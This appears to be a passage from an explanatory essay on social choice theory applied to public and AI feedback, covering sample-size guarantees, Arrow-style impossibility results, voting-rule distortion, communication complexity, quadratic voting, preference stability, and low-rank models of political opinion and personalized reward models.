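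This is possible because a random committee mostly errs on close questions, where an error does little harm. If it wrongly rejects the pool, it disappoints 5,200 people instead of 4,800. An error would be serious on a question that divides the town 90 to 10, but even a modest committee will hardly ever make one. A larger town still has reason to appoint a larger committee, because the same rate of error disappoints more people. If each extra member costs a fixed amount, the best size grows as the two-thirds power of the population, so a town eight times as large should have a committee about four times as large.

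The committee's members must consider every issue, and the result assumes that the council can decide each one separately. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) drops both assumptions. There may be infinitely many issues, each weighted by importance. The planner draws an issue at random, with more important issues coming up more often, then draws a random person and records how that person ranks the possible outcomes. After many such draws, the planner must choose a *package*, which settles every issue, including those that were never drawn. Only some packages are allowed. For example, a council with money for three projects can't approve twenty, even if each has majority support.

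With yes-or-no issues, a package's score is the chance that it agrees with a random person on a random issue. The planner sees only its score in the sample, and the package with the best sample score may have got it by luck. Suppose people are evenly divided on every issue, so that every package truly scores 50 per cent. If the planner tests 1,000 unrelated packages against 100 sampled answers, the best will score about 66 per cent by luck, or about 55 per cent with 1,000 answers. Statisticians call this overfitting, and it gets worse as the planner has more genuinely different packages to choose from.

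### Flexibility and the VC dimension

The *Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension* measures this freedom of choice. It is the size of the largest set of issues on which the allowed packages include every possible combination of yes and no. If a council has 20 proposed projects and may approve any combination, the VC dimension is 20. If it can afford at most three, the VC dimension is 3, because every combination is possible on any three projects, but no allowed package approves four. If it must accept or reject the whole list, the VC dimension is 1.

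Qiu uses a standard result from statistical learning theory. Let d be the VC dimension, ε the error that the planner will tolerate and δ the acceptable chance of failure. Then for some constant c, a sample of

(c/ε²) × d × (log d + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))

answers is enough for every allowed package's sample score to be within ε of its true score. Because this covers all packages at once, the planner can safely choose the one with the best sample score, which will be within 2ε of the best available. The constant is unspecified, so the formula gives proportions and not a number of interviews. For an error of three points and 95 per cent confidence, the council that may approve any combination of 20 projects needs about eight times as many answers as the council that can afford three.

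The formula leaves out the population's size for the same reason an ordinary poll can ignore it. Each answer is a fresh random draw, and its value as evidence about the average doesn't depend on how many people were left out. The planner needs extra data to rule out packages that score well in the sample by luck. The number of issues need not matter either, as long as the choices on them are linked closely enough to keep d small. If infinitely many issues can each be decided independently, d is infinite and the formula gives no guarantee.

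When issues have more than two outcomes, Qiu lets the planner score a package by how closely its rankings match those in the sample. With a finite number of issues and m outcomes each, the sample needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of issues times m log m. A smaller sample may be enough if the planner knows how the issues are connected.

Both guarantees concern an average over issues, so a package can score well and still be badly wrong on an issue that rarely comes up but matters enormously to a few people. The guarantees also require random draws, so a planner who relies on volunteers faces Meng's problem again.

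### What more sampling cannot fix

A larger sample removes statistical error but not the conflict behind Arrow's theorem. Qiu proves two versions of the theorem for planners who work from samples. The weaker one applies when every issue has at least three outcomes and every combination of rankings is allowed. No method can then satisfy Arrow's Pareto and independence conditions on each issue and also satisfy *convergence*. Convergence requires the method to settle on one order for any two outcomes unless the population is exactly split over them. Each condition must hold for every population, with probability approaching 1 as the sample grows.

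Qiu needs no separate condition against dictators because the samples don't identify anyone. The proof divides the population into an odd number of equal blocs, with everyone in a bloc sharing the same ranking. No two outcomes can tie, so convergence forces a definite result, and the blocs behave like the voters in Arrow's theorem.

Real decisions are usually more constrained than this, and the stronger theorem covers any set of allowed packages. Draw an arrow from outcome u to outcome v of the same issue if swapping them in any allowed package that ranks v above u gives another allowed package. If the arrows for even one issue form a loop through three or more outcomes, no method can satisfy the Pareto condition together with adapted versions of independence and convergence. These versions apply only to pairs of outcomes that the planner can swap in both directions, but independence must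 now hold even if people's views on other issues also change.

Qiu illustrates the arrows with a jury that ranks acquittal, community service and prison for several defendants. For someone accused of an unrelated fraud, the jury may rank the three in any order, so the arrows run both ways and form a loop. Jurors may feel bound not to punish a man accused of a small burglary more harshly than another defendant who stole ten times as much. They can always move him towards leniency but not always back, so the arrows run one way and there is no loop. Such constraints can make a consistent method possible. For any loop-free pattern of arrows, Qiu constructs at least one set of packages that has those arrows, and possibly some extra ones, for which a method meets all the conditions. It is not known whether such a method exists for every loop-free set of packages.

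### Sampling feedback for AI

In RLHF, an issue is a prompt with two possible responses, and an annotator's pick is one sampled answer. The packages are the different ways the trained model could behave.

Qiu's guarantee would cover the unseen people, prompts and responses that Halpern and colleagues list if every comparison were drawn at random. Annotators would have to be a random sample of the population whose preferences count, and prompts would have to appear in proportion to their importance. The responses would also have to resemble the finished model's, which is hard to arrange because training changes how the model responds.

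The number of comparisons can also give a false impression of how many people a developer has heard from. If 50 annotators make 2,000 comparisons each, the developer has 100,000 comparisons from only 50 people. On any question where people hold firm and differing views, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, even if the 50 are a random sample. More comparisons from the same annotators would cover more prompts but would not reduce that margin.

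Language models are also so flexible, with billions of parameters and a very large VC dimension, that Qiu's formula would probably require more comparisons than any developer could collect. But the formula allows for the worst case, and Qiu argues that tendencies a model acquires before this stage of training limit what it can become. Nobody can reliably measure how much, so developers have to test a model on prompts they kept out of its training, against the judgements of people they also kept out.

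### Who counts as the public

All of this assumes that the population has already been chosen. Dai (2026) asks which population to choose in *Who is the public?*, an account of a workshop at the University of California, Berkeley, on public feedback for AI. One option is the users of an AI product. Dai has studied posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT and thinks they broadly reflected ChatGPT's users and their concerns in the period studied, but calls users "a very particular choice" of public. Records of use show what people do in real situations, but not why they do it or what happens afterwards.

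Dai reports that a typical academic study pays respondents up to $10 an hour, less than the minimum wage in 30 US states, and that the workshop's participants were unsure how this affects who signs up. Dai would trust a poll to about one significant figure. That is enough to detect a large gap, such as the one between AI experts, who are mostly positive about AI, and a representative sample of Americans, who are mostly negative.

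A third approach is to let anyone report a problem. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose combining such reports to evaluate AI systems already in use. By design, whether people respond depends strongly on their experience, because they write in when something has happened to them. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful medical advice to 10,000 of its million users. If 5 per cent of them report it, and 0.05 per cent of the other users report something else, about half of all reports will concern the harmful advice, which 1 per cent of users received.

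The share of reports is therefore a poor estimate of how common a problem is. But people who volunteer reports choose the subject, whereas people in a poll can answer only what the pollster thought to ask. Five hundred similar reports can reveal a problem that no pollster had asked about. A developer could then ask a random sample of users about it to learn how common it is, although that sample would leave out people who never use a chatbot but live next to a new data centre.

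## How much does each person need to say?

After choosing whom to ask, a planner must decide how much to ask each person. A tick on a ballot paper gives a few bits of information and leaves out whatever else the voter thinks of the options. Longer questions gather more information but take time, and people guess when they get tired. The planner therefore needs to know how much information a short ballot can lose, and which extra question would recover the most.

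### Distortion

Suppose 100 people choose between A and B. Fifty-one of them value A at 0.51 and B at 0.49, so they barely care which wins. The other 49 value B at 1 and A at 0. A majority vote picks A, which has a total utility of 51 × 0.51 = 26.01. B's total is 51 × 0.49 + 49 = 73.99, about 2.8 times as much. Even an accurate count picks A, because the ballots don't show how much each person cares.

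The *distortion* of a rule is the worst such ratio that it can produce:

distortion = highest possible value of (average utility of the best option ÷ average utility of the option the rule picks)

The search for the worst case covers every set of ballots and all the utilities that could have produced them. A rule with a distortion of 1 would never lose any utility. In *Distortion in Social Choice Problems*, Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021) trace the idea to a 2006 paper and survey the work that followed.

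Most of this work assumes that each person's utilities add up to 1. Without a limit like this, one voter might care a million times more than everyone else, and no rule that uses only rankings could guarantee anything. Fixing the total makes utilities comparable between people by assumption, a comparison Arrow refused to make.

With two options, the worst case is a slightly more extreme version of the example. Half the people barely prefer A to B, the other half care only about B, and the rule breaks the tie in favour of A. B then has three times A's utility. Every rule that always names a single winner has to break such ties, so none has a distortion below 3.

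Worst-case distortion grows with the number of options. Under plurality voting, where the option with the most first places wins, the winner among m options has at least 1/m of the first places. Each of those supporters values it at 1/m or more, because a person's favourite is worth at least their average of 1/m per option. The winner's average utility is therefore at least 1/m², while no option can average more than 1, so the distortion is at most m², or 100 for ten options. Other rules that name a single winner from rankings can improve on this only by a constant factor.

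There is no limit to how much worse the Borda count's winner can be than the best option. Suppose three voters rank four options A, X, B, C; B, X, C, A; and C, X, A, B. With three points for first place, two for second, one for third and none for last, X wins with 6 points and the others get 4 each. If each voter values only their favourite, X is worth nothing to any of them.

Lotteries do much better. A coin toss between A and B in the tied example gives an expected utility halfway between the two, which cuts the ratio from 3 to 1.5. With m options, the distortion of the best lottery grows as √m instead of m². These formulas leave out constants, which matter on a short ballot, so *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues, 2026) computes figures for up to five options. It covers scoring rules, which award fixed points for each place in a ranking. The randomised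 version picks each option with a probability proportional to its points.

| Options | Best scoring rule, single winner | Best scoring rule, lottery | No lottery of any kind can beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 1.87 | 1.84 |
| 4 | 8.33 | 2.19 | 2.09 |
| 5 | 11.42 | 2.47 | 2.30 |

In all the worst cases, each person values their top few options equally and the rest at nothing. Few real electorates have preferences like that. Ebadian and colleagues also give a fast way to find the lottery with the smallest possible loss for a known set of rankings. This suits a planner who already has the ballots and doesn't need a guarantee that holds for every other election.

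### Voters and options in a common space

Politics often has more structure than this. If voters and candidates are points in a space of opinions, and each voter ranks the candidates from nearest to farthest, the natural aim is to elect a candidate whose average distance from the voters is small. Distortion is then the winner's average distance divided by the smallest average distance of any candidate. The voting rule can be applied without knowing where anyone is, or even how many dimensions the space has.

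Suppose A is at 0 on a line and B is at 1. Half the voters are near the middle, slightly closer to A, and the other half are at 1. The average distance from the voters is about 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. The ratio is 3 again, but in this setting more candidates need not make it worse, because some rules guarantee a distortion of at most 3 for any number of candidates. No rule that names a single winner can guarantee less.

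For lotteries, the exact answer is still open, though only just. Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*, prove that a lottery can achieve 2.1248, while an earlier result shows that none can go below 2.1126. Their rule comes from a game in which two players each name a candidate and a random voter picks the one they prefer. A player's best strategy is to mix candidates in certain proportions, and those proportions can serve as a lottery. Cai and colleagues change how the game is scored to get a better mix. (The main ideas in their proof came from two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.)

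A lottery over many candidates is hard to explain to voters, and may include candidates most of them strongly dislike. Seddighin and Seddighin (2026) show in *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates* that a lottery over two candidates is enough to get distortion below 3. In general, their proof gives only a tiny improvement, and no lottery over two candidates can guarantee better than 7/3. But if half the voters share a favourite, a simple formula reaches 7/3.

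The small constants depend on a strong assumption about indifferent voters. In a common space, a voter who is indifferent between two distant candidates must be far from both, so they lose something whichever wins. Someone who neither swims nor pays for the swimming pool loses nothing whichever way the referendum goes, so no point in such a space can represent them. The assumption seems reasonable for candidates along a political spectrum, but much less reasonable for a list of local projects that each affect a different group.

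### Counting the bits

The *communication complexity* of a voting rule is the number of bits that voters must send in the worst case to determine the winner, using the most efficient method of questioning them. *Communication Complexity of Common Voting Rules* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2004) ranks eleven rules by this measure. Plurality needs the least communication, instant-runoff voting needs the third least, and the Borda count is among the rules that need the most.

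Instant-runoff voting needs little information from the average voter because an official can ask for names one at a time. Everyone names a favourite, and after each elimination only the supporters of the eliminated option name another. When i options remain, the weakest has at most 1/i of the votes. With 100 options, the average voter therefore names at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 5.2 options, which takes about 34 bits. A full ranking takes 525 bits, and the Borda count may need nearly all of that information.

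Xia and Conitzer (2010), in *Compilation Complexity of Common Voting Rules*, define *compilation complexity* as the fewest bits officials can use to summarise the votes already in and still determine the winner when the rest arrive. The clerk who wrote down only who was ahead kept too little information to do this. The pool referendum takes 10,000 bits of communication, but its tally fits into 14.

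A rule can require little information on one measure and a lot on the other. For the Borda count, an official needs only a running total for each option. With 10,000 voters and 100 options, the totals fit into about 2,000 bits, while the full rankings contain over five million bits. An official who summarises one district's instant-runoff ballots may have to record how the votes would divide after every possible set of eliminations, because the eliminations will also depend on other districts' ballots.

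Both measures assume that the rule's winner is the right one. Mandal and co-authors asked instead how many bits each voter must send to achieve a given distortion if the planner can design any question. Anshelevich and colleagues report that, with m options, a distortion of d takes roughly m/d bits per voter if the planner fixes the questions in advance, and m/d³ if the planner randomises them. For 1,000 options and a distortion of 10, that means about 100 bits with fixed questions and about one with random ones, ignoring constants and logarithms. A full ranking of 1,000 options carries more than 8,500 bits, yet a rule that picks a single winner from such rankings may have a distortion of the order of a million. Rankings don't show how strongly voters feel, so the choice of question can matter far more than the length of the answer.

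A common space doesn't remove the trade-off. Kempe (2019), in *Communication, Distortion, and Randomness in Metric Voting*, shows that a rule can have any two of these three properties, but not all three: low distortion, short messages and no use of chance. With n candidates and one message of b bits from each voter, every rule that doesn't use chance has a distortion of at least (2n − 4)/b − 1. For 100 candidates and ten bits, that is 18.6. A rule that elects the favourite of one randomly chosen voter has a distortion just under 3, and needs about seven bits from that voter and none from anybody else. But this distortion is an average over the random draw, and in any one election the chosen voter might have very unusual preferences.

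Asking questions over several rounds reduces how much people must say, but not to zero. *Tree Plurality Veto* (2026) proves that a method that uses no randomness needs at least 2v/(α + 1) bits in total from v voters to guarantee a distortion of α, however many rounds it uses. For 10,000 voters and a distortion of 3, that is 5,000 bits, or an average of half a bit each.

### One comparison or two

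AI developers usually ask people for pairwise comparisons. Ge and colleagues use a geometric argument to prove that one comparison per person is enough to find the option that is best on average. They treat a person's tastes as an arrow in the space of features. Each comparison is a direction in that space, and the answer shows whether the arrow leans towards that direction or away from it. If the researcher picks directions at random and averages those the arrow leans towards, everything at right angles to the arrow cancels out and the result points along it. Averaging over people then gives the average taste.

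In Ge and colleagues' calculation, every arrow has the same length, so someone who cares a little about everything counts as much as someone who cares a great deal, just as when each person's utilities add up to 1. If people differ in how much they care overall, the method finds the option that would be best if they all cared equally.

Without this geometry, one comparison per person can favour the wrong option however many people answer. Suppose 70 per cent of people prefer A by one unit and 30 per cent prefer B by three. B is better on average, by 0.2 units. If answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, the first group picks A 73 per cent of the time and the second only 5 per cent, so A wins 53 per cent of the comparisons. Strong preferences are underweighted because the probability of picking an option cannot exceed 100 per cent.

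*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) studies what happens if each person answers the same question several times. The repeats distinguish people who always pick the same option from people who waver. The number of repeats needed to rank the options grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility between two options, so halving the gap adds a fixed number of repeats. A more obvious method, which estimates each person's utilities and averages the estimates, needs repeats in proportion to 1/Δ² because its estimates are biased.

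Developers may not have even a few repeated answers from each person. Aiyer and Shao note that an early data set from LM Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, and those votes weren't repeats of one question. The theory also treats repeated answers as independent, so a person who remembers their first answer and sticks to it will seem more certain than they are.

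A second comparison also helps planners who care about more than the average. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one response is worth 2 to everybody and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but a planner who multiplies utilities, as one common egalitarian measure does, prefers the first. One comparison per person isn't enough to guide this choice, because a divided population and an indifferent one can give the same answers. Chidambaram and co-authors proved this for people who answer with Bradley–Terry noise, and Ge and colleagues proved it for people who always pick what they prefer.

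Two answers from the same person can reveal the difference. In a town divided between people who want better services and people who want lower taxes, someone's answer about the library helps to predict their answer about the pool, which it wouldn't if opinions on the two were unrelated. Under the right conditions, such patterns make it possible to recover the whole distribution of tastes from two comparisons per person, though this takes more people than estimating the average. Ge and colleagues observe that developers typically don't keep annotators' identities with their answers, so answers from the same person can't be matched. Keeping an anonymous label for each annotator would take almost no extra work.

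Asking people for their favourite of three options can also reveal differences that pairwise comparisons can't. Suppose half of one population ranks three options A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, while in a second population all six rankings are equally common. Every pair splits evenly in both populations, but nobody in the first would choose B as their favourite of the three, while a third of the second would. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that, under certain conditions, best-of-three answers identify the distribution of tastes almost completely. Voting theory also supports asking about three options. When voters and candidates are placed in a common space, rules that use only the totals for each pair can't get below a distortion of 3, while Cai and colleagues reach 7/3 using only how often each candidate is the favourite among three.

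Halpern and colleagues add that the time people take to answer may indicate how strongly they feel, without requiring any extra effort from them. A quick answer often means the choice was easy, but a slow one may only mean that the responses were long or the person was interrupted. A developer would therefore have to compare each person's times with that person's usual pace.

### Asking how much people care

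The direct approach is to ask people how strongly they feel. If the 100 voters had scored A and B from 0 to 10, the 51 lukewarm voters would have given both about 5, the other 49 would have given B 10 and A 0, and B would have won by about 745 points to 255. This works only if people use the scale in the same way. If everyone gives their favourite 10 and the other option 0, whether from habit or to gain influence, the result is the same as a majority vote.

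Even coarse questions help a good deal. Anshelevich and colleagues report that asking each person one well-chosen question about how much they value an option cuts the worst-case distortion from the order of m² to the order of m, where m is the number of options, for a rule that already has everyone's ranking. A ballot can also ask people to list all the options they value above a given level. *The Distortion of Threshold Approval Multiwinner Voting* (2026) shows that with t such levels, and a lottery to pick a committee of fixed size, the best achievable distortion grows as m^(1/(t+1)). For 1,000 options, m^(1/(t+1)) is about 32 with one level, 10 with two and 6 with three, so most of the improvement comes from the first few levels. Ge and colleagues found that a single question asking whether someone *strongly* prefers one option can replace two ordinary comparisons, provided the researcher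 controls how different the options are.

*Quadratic voting* lets people show how strongly they care about an issue. Each person has a budget of tokens, and casting v votes on an issue takes v² tokens. After v votes, the next one takes 2v + 1 tokens, two more than the one before, so people stop when another vote is no longer worth the tokens. Someone who cares twice as much therefore casts twice as many votes. If every vote took the same number of tokens, people would spend their whole budget on the issue they cared about most.

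In 2019, Democrats in the Colorado House of Representatives used quadratic voting to decide which spending bills to prioritise. Each legislator had 100 tokens, and an equal-pay bill came first. The vote showed that busy legislators can use the system, but not that its ranking was better than one from a show of hands, because nobody had an independent measure of how much the legislators cared. Quarfoot and colleagues (2017) ran a more informative test in *Quadratic Voting in the Wild*, randomly assigning people to a quadratic survey or one with ordinary rating scales. They found some evidence that the quadratic survey showed more clearly what the most strongly motivated people wanted.

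The main objection concerns the budget. If votes cost money, a rich person's whim can outbid a poor person's need. Equal budgets of tokens avoid this but measure only how much someone cares about one issue compared with the others on the ballot. A person who cares equally about four issues can buy five votes on each with 100 tokens, while someone who cares about only one can buy ten on that, even if the first person has more at stake. With a single issue and nothing else to spend tokens on, everybody buys ten votes, and A beats B by 510 to 490. (Friends can also share out their purchases, since ten votes cost one person 100 tokens but two people only 50 between them.)

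### How steady the answers are

A finer question is useful only if people have a settled answer to it. Boerstler and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Participants answered the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks. On controversial cases they changed their answers about 10 to 18 per cent of the time on average, with large differences between individuals. Answers tended to be less stable when people took longer over them or found the choice difficult.

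Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with more than 400 people over three to five sessions, and found changes in about 6 to 20 per cent of cases. They also fitted a simple model of how each participant decided. For several people, the model changed between sessions, which suggests that some of the changes in the cases were changes of mind rather than slips.

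Slips that are equally common on both sides weaken a result but don't reverse it. Suppose 52 per cent of a town supports the pool and everyone has a 15 per cent chance of giving the wrong answer. The survey will show about 51.4 per cent in favour, and the council will need roughly twice as many interviews to detect the majority. If supporters slip 15 per cent of the time and opponents only 5 per cent, the survey will show 46.6 per cent in favour, and a larger sample will not correct this. Asking the same people again would reveal the difference.

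Aiyer and Shao's method relies on people wavering most when a choice is close. The kidney studies give this some support, since hard choices produced less stable answers. But the method would give the wrong result for a participant who picked one patient in the first week and, after thinking it over, the other in the second. That person may hold a firm view both times, and a planner would have to ask why they changed before deciding which answer to use.

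## Do the preferences of large populations vary along only a few dimensions?

People's opinions on different issues are often correlated, as views on the library and the pool were in the town divided over services and taxes. If a few such patterns account for most answers, a few numbers per person can summarise thousands of opinions. Political scientists have looked for these patterns in votes and surveys for decades, and AI researchers now look for them in annotators' comparisons.

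### A table built from two factors

Suppose five residents of the town score five proposals, with positive numbers for support and negative numbers for opposition. Each resident has a taste for public spending and a taste for new building, and each proposal has a spending weight and a building weight. A resident's score for a proposal is their taste for spending times its spending weight, plus their taste for building times its building weight.

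| | Spending | Building | Library hours | Pool | Housing | Sell the park | Cut tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Spending weight* | | | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| *Building weight* | | | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ann | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | −1 | −4 |
| Ben | 2 | −1 | 2 | 1 | −1 | −3 | −4 |
| Cara | −1 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Dan | −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Eva | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

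Ann's score for the pool, for example, is 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3. Statisticians call the two tastes *latent factors* because researchers have to infer them from the answers. A table has *low rank* if it can be reproduced from far fewer factors than it has people or questions.

Here 20 numbers (ten tastes and ten weights) reproduce 25 scores, which saves little. But with 10,000 residents and 300 proposals, the full table has three million scores, and two factors need only 2 × (10,000 + 300) = 20,600 numbers, less than 1 per cent as many.

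Low rank also lets a planner fill in answers that nobody gave. The planner can infer a newcomer's taste for spending from their score for library hours and their taste for building from their score for housing, then use both to predict the rest of their row. If the council adds a proposal, the planner can work out its two weights from Ann's and Ben's scores alone. A finite set of answers might therefore complete Konya and colleagues' endless table, provided that new people and new questions bring no new factors. A planner who only wants the highest average score needs just the average tastes (0.4 for spending and 0.6 for building), as in Ge and colleagues' model.

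People's answers include slips and personal quirks, so no small number of factors fits them exactly. The aim is to find a few factors that predict most answers, and fewer factors take less data to estimate. *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Lee, Sun and Liu, 2024) studies reward models that use annotators' characteristics, such as age and education. With 20 characteristics and 4,096 features of each response, a model with a separate number for each pairing of characteristic and feature has 81,920 numbers to estimate. A model with two factors has 8,232, and by the paper's error bound it needs roughly a tenth as many comparisons to guarantee the same accuracy.

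Film recommendations made the method famous. In 2006 Netflix offered a million dollars for better predictions of its customers' ratings, and Chen and Bayati (2021), in *Learning to Recommend Using Non-Uniform Data*, note that the winners relied partly on latent factors. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, and Polis, an online discussion tool, also fit factors to people's votes. Most guarantees for filling in a table of ratings assume that every cell is equally likely to contain an answer, but people mostly rate films they chose to watch. Chen and Bayati's method allows some cells to be more likely to contain an answer than others. It still assumes that whether an answer is missing is unrelated to what the answer would have been. Meng warned about cases where the two are correlated.

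### Legislators and citizens

The best evidence that political preferences vary along only a few dimensions comes from legislatures. *Patterns of Congressional Voting* (Poole and Rosenthal, 1990) analysed the whole record of roll-call votes in the US Congress from 1789 to 1985 and found one predominant dimension and, in some periods, a weaker second one. According to Voteview's *About the project*, the main dimension has mostly run from liberal to conservative, while the second has captured splits within the parties over issues such as slavery, currency and civil rights.

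In 1964 the American political scientist Philip Converse argued that ordinary citizens' views have much less structure. He used the word *constraint* for how well one of a person's views predicts the others. *The Structure of Political Choices* (Marble and Tyler, 2021) distinguishes constraint from the number of dimensions. Suppose that Dan, who dislikes both spending and building, supports the pool because his daughter swims. His exception weakens constraint, but it doesn't add a dimension, because it doesn't help predict anyone else's answers. A population with many such exceptions can therefore have a single shared dimension that explains very little of the variation in its views.

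To measure both, Marble and Tyler hid a random tenth of the answers in each data set, fitted a model to the rest, and checked how well it predicted the hidden answers. They compared a model that gives each person a single left–right position to one that makes the same prediction for everybody.

| Data | Correct with one dimension | Gain over one prediction for all |
|---|---|---|
| US Senate votes, 2005–07 | Nearly 90% | About 20 points |
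| Survey of state legislators | 83% | Over 20 points |
| Questionnaire for candidates | 75% | Under 10 points |
| Public, general policy questions | 69% | 7 points |
| Public, bills before Congress | 71% | 8 points |

The Senate data cover 102 people and 645 votes, which make a table of about 65,800 cells. The one-dimensional model uses one number per person and two per vote, 1,392 in all, or almost fifty times fewer than the number of cells. It still correctly predicts most of the votes that were not used to fit it. For the public, the same kind of model correctly predicts only about a fifth of the otherwise unpredictable answers. The candidates' questionnaire is an exception among the data on politicians, though most of its answers are missing and its wording varied between states and years.

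Adding dimensions improved predictions little or not at all for most groups, and often made them worse for the public through overfitting. The method doesn't seem to be at fault, since Marble and Tyler point out that similar models of Netflix ratings keep improving until they have 30 to 60 dimensions.

State legislators answering a survey were almost as predictable as senators casting votes, so the predictability of senators' votes probably doesn't come mainly from party pressure or party leaders' influence over the agenda. Citizens remained much less predictable than politicians when researchers asked both groups the same questions. Marble and Tyler conclude that nearly all of the gap between politicians and citizens comes from the people and not from the questions.

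### Personal views and unreliable answers

An answer that the left–right dimension fails to predict may be a firm personal view or close to a guess. To distinguish the two, Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan (2018), in *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability*, used a survey that asked 1,137 Americans 13 policy questions in January 2014 and asked 513 of them again in late February. Their model treats each answer as the sum of a shared left–right position, a stable personal view on that issue, and a part that changes from one survey to the next.

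On average, the shared dimension accounted for 14 per cent of the variation between people, stable personal views for 42 per cent, and unstable answers for 45 per cent. Views on marijuana and immigration were fairly stable but almost impossible to predict from people's other views. On the questions that both citizens and state legislators answered, the shared dimension accounted for 55 per cent of the variation among legislators and 15 per cent among citizens.

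Adding a second dimension raised the shared part from 14 to 24 per cent. This may not conflict with Marble and Tyler's result, because the two studies measured different things. Lauderdale and colleagues estimated how much variation the dimensions explain in the answers used to fit the model, while Marble and Tyler counted correct predictions of hidden yes-or-no answers. The second dimension could be real but too weak to change many predictions, or it could partly be due to chance in the sample. Even if it is real, more than half of the stable variation is specific to each person.

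Some political scientists think these figures make the public look more confused than it is. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, blame errors in single survey questions and recommend averaging many questions on the same broad subject, such as government involvement in the economy. Suppose people's economic and moral views have a true correlation of 0.6, but half the variance in any single answer is noise. One answer on each subject would then have a correlation of only 0.3, while averages of ten answers on each would have a correlation of about 0.55. Freeze and Montgomery (2015), in *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint*, also argue that the public's instability and incoherence are overstated.

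Estimates of the noise in survey answers depend on the method used. *Measurement error when surveying issue positions* attributes 23 per cent of the variation in answers to random error, about half the share that Lauderdale and colleagues attribute to instability. But the Lauderdale figure also includes real changes of mind between January and February, which two rounds of a survey cannot separate from random error.

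Averaging removes real preferences as well as noise. If someone is conservative on most moral questions but firmly in favour of legal marijuana, averaging their answers to moral questions hides that view. This is harmless for predicting which party they will vote for, but a government deciding whether to legalise marijuana needs to know it.

The choice of questions and answer options also affects the results. Researchers reported that constraint among Americans rose sharply between 1956 and 1972, but *Ideological Constraint in the Mass Public* attributes most of this rise to new survey questions. In the 2014 survey, the most ideological issues were Medicare, taxes, social security and health care, so a survey limited to those four would have made the public's views look more ideological. When Lauderdale and colleagues reduced the answer options to three (the status quo and a change in either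 direction), the share explained by the left–right dimension rose from 14 to 20 per cent. People apparently have steadier views on which way policy should move than on how far.

Using British surveys, Vivyan, Lauderdale and Hanretty (2025) later argued in *Idiosyncratic Issue Opinion and Political Choice* that these personal combinations of views are widespread, affect how people vote, and make electoral politics highly multidimensional. Marble and Tyler would say instead that the public has one dimension and weak constraint. Under either description, compressing the table to one or two numbers per person would leave out most of the stable preferences of most citizens, although it works well for US senators.

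### Shared scores and personal weights

In AI feedback, the table has a row for each person and a column for each possible response to each possible prompt, so nearly all of it is empty. To predict scores for new responses, researchers use a language model to turn each prompt and response into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that captures features of the text. A simple reward model gives each number a weight, just as Ge and colleagues' model weights each feature.

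A separate set of weights for every person would take far more data than anyone has. *LoRe* (2025), short for low-rank reward modelling, instead learns a few basic scores that everyone shares, and gives each person a blend of them:

score for person u = w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + … + w_K S_K

Each S is a basic score for the response, and the w's are person u's weights. If S₁ rewarded brevity and S₂ rewarded warmth, someone who wants short answers and doesn't care about tone would have a high w₁ and a low w₂. With embeddings of 4,096 numbers, separate models for 1,000 people need about 4.1 million weights. Eight shared scores, plus eight weights per person, need about 41,000. A newcomer adds eight more, which the method is meant to learn from a handful of comparisons. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) applies the same idea inside the reward model, building each person's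 adjustments from a shared part and a smaller personal part.

*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looks for the shared scores without fitting any to individual people. For each of 550,000 comparisons, it subtracts the rejected response's embedding from the preferred one's. *Principal component analysis* then finds the direction along which these differences vary most, then the direction at right angles to the first along which they vary most, and so on. The paper treats each direction as a possible score.

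With the smaller of two reward models, the first direction had the best overall accuracy, while the tenth and thirteenth did better on particular qualities. On comparisons about humour, one direction was right 96 per cent of the time, against 69 per cent for a single trained score. Luo and colleagues tested 100 directions and picked the best for each quality, which inflates the measured accuracy, although luck alone could hardly produce 96 per cent. More fundamentally, their training data don't identify who made each comparison, and an AI model made some of them. The directions therefore show how preferred responses differ from rejected ones, but not whether people differ from each other.

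### Separating the shared part from the personal part

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tested whether people differ in this way. They split each person's weights into a shared part and a personal adjustment:

weights for person u = shared weights + adjustment for person u

Setting every adjustment to zero leaves a single reward model for the whole population, so comparing predictions with and without the adjustments measures how much accounting for personal differences improves them. Unlike LoRe's weights, the adjustments can be negative, so the model can represent one person liking exactly what another dislikes.

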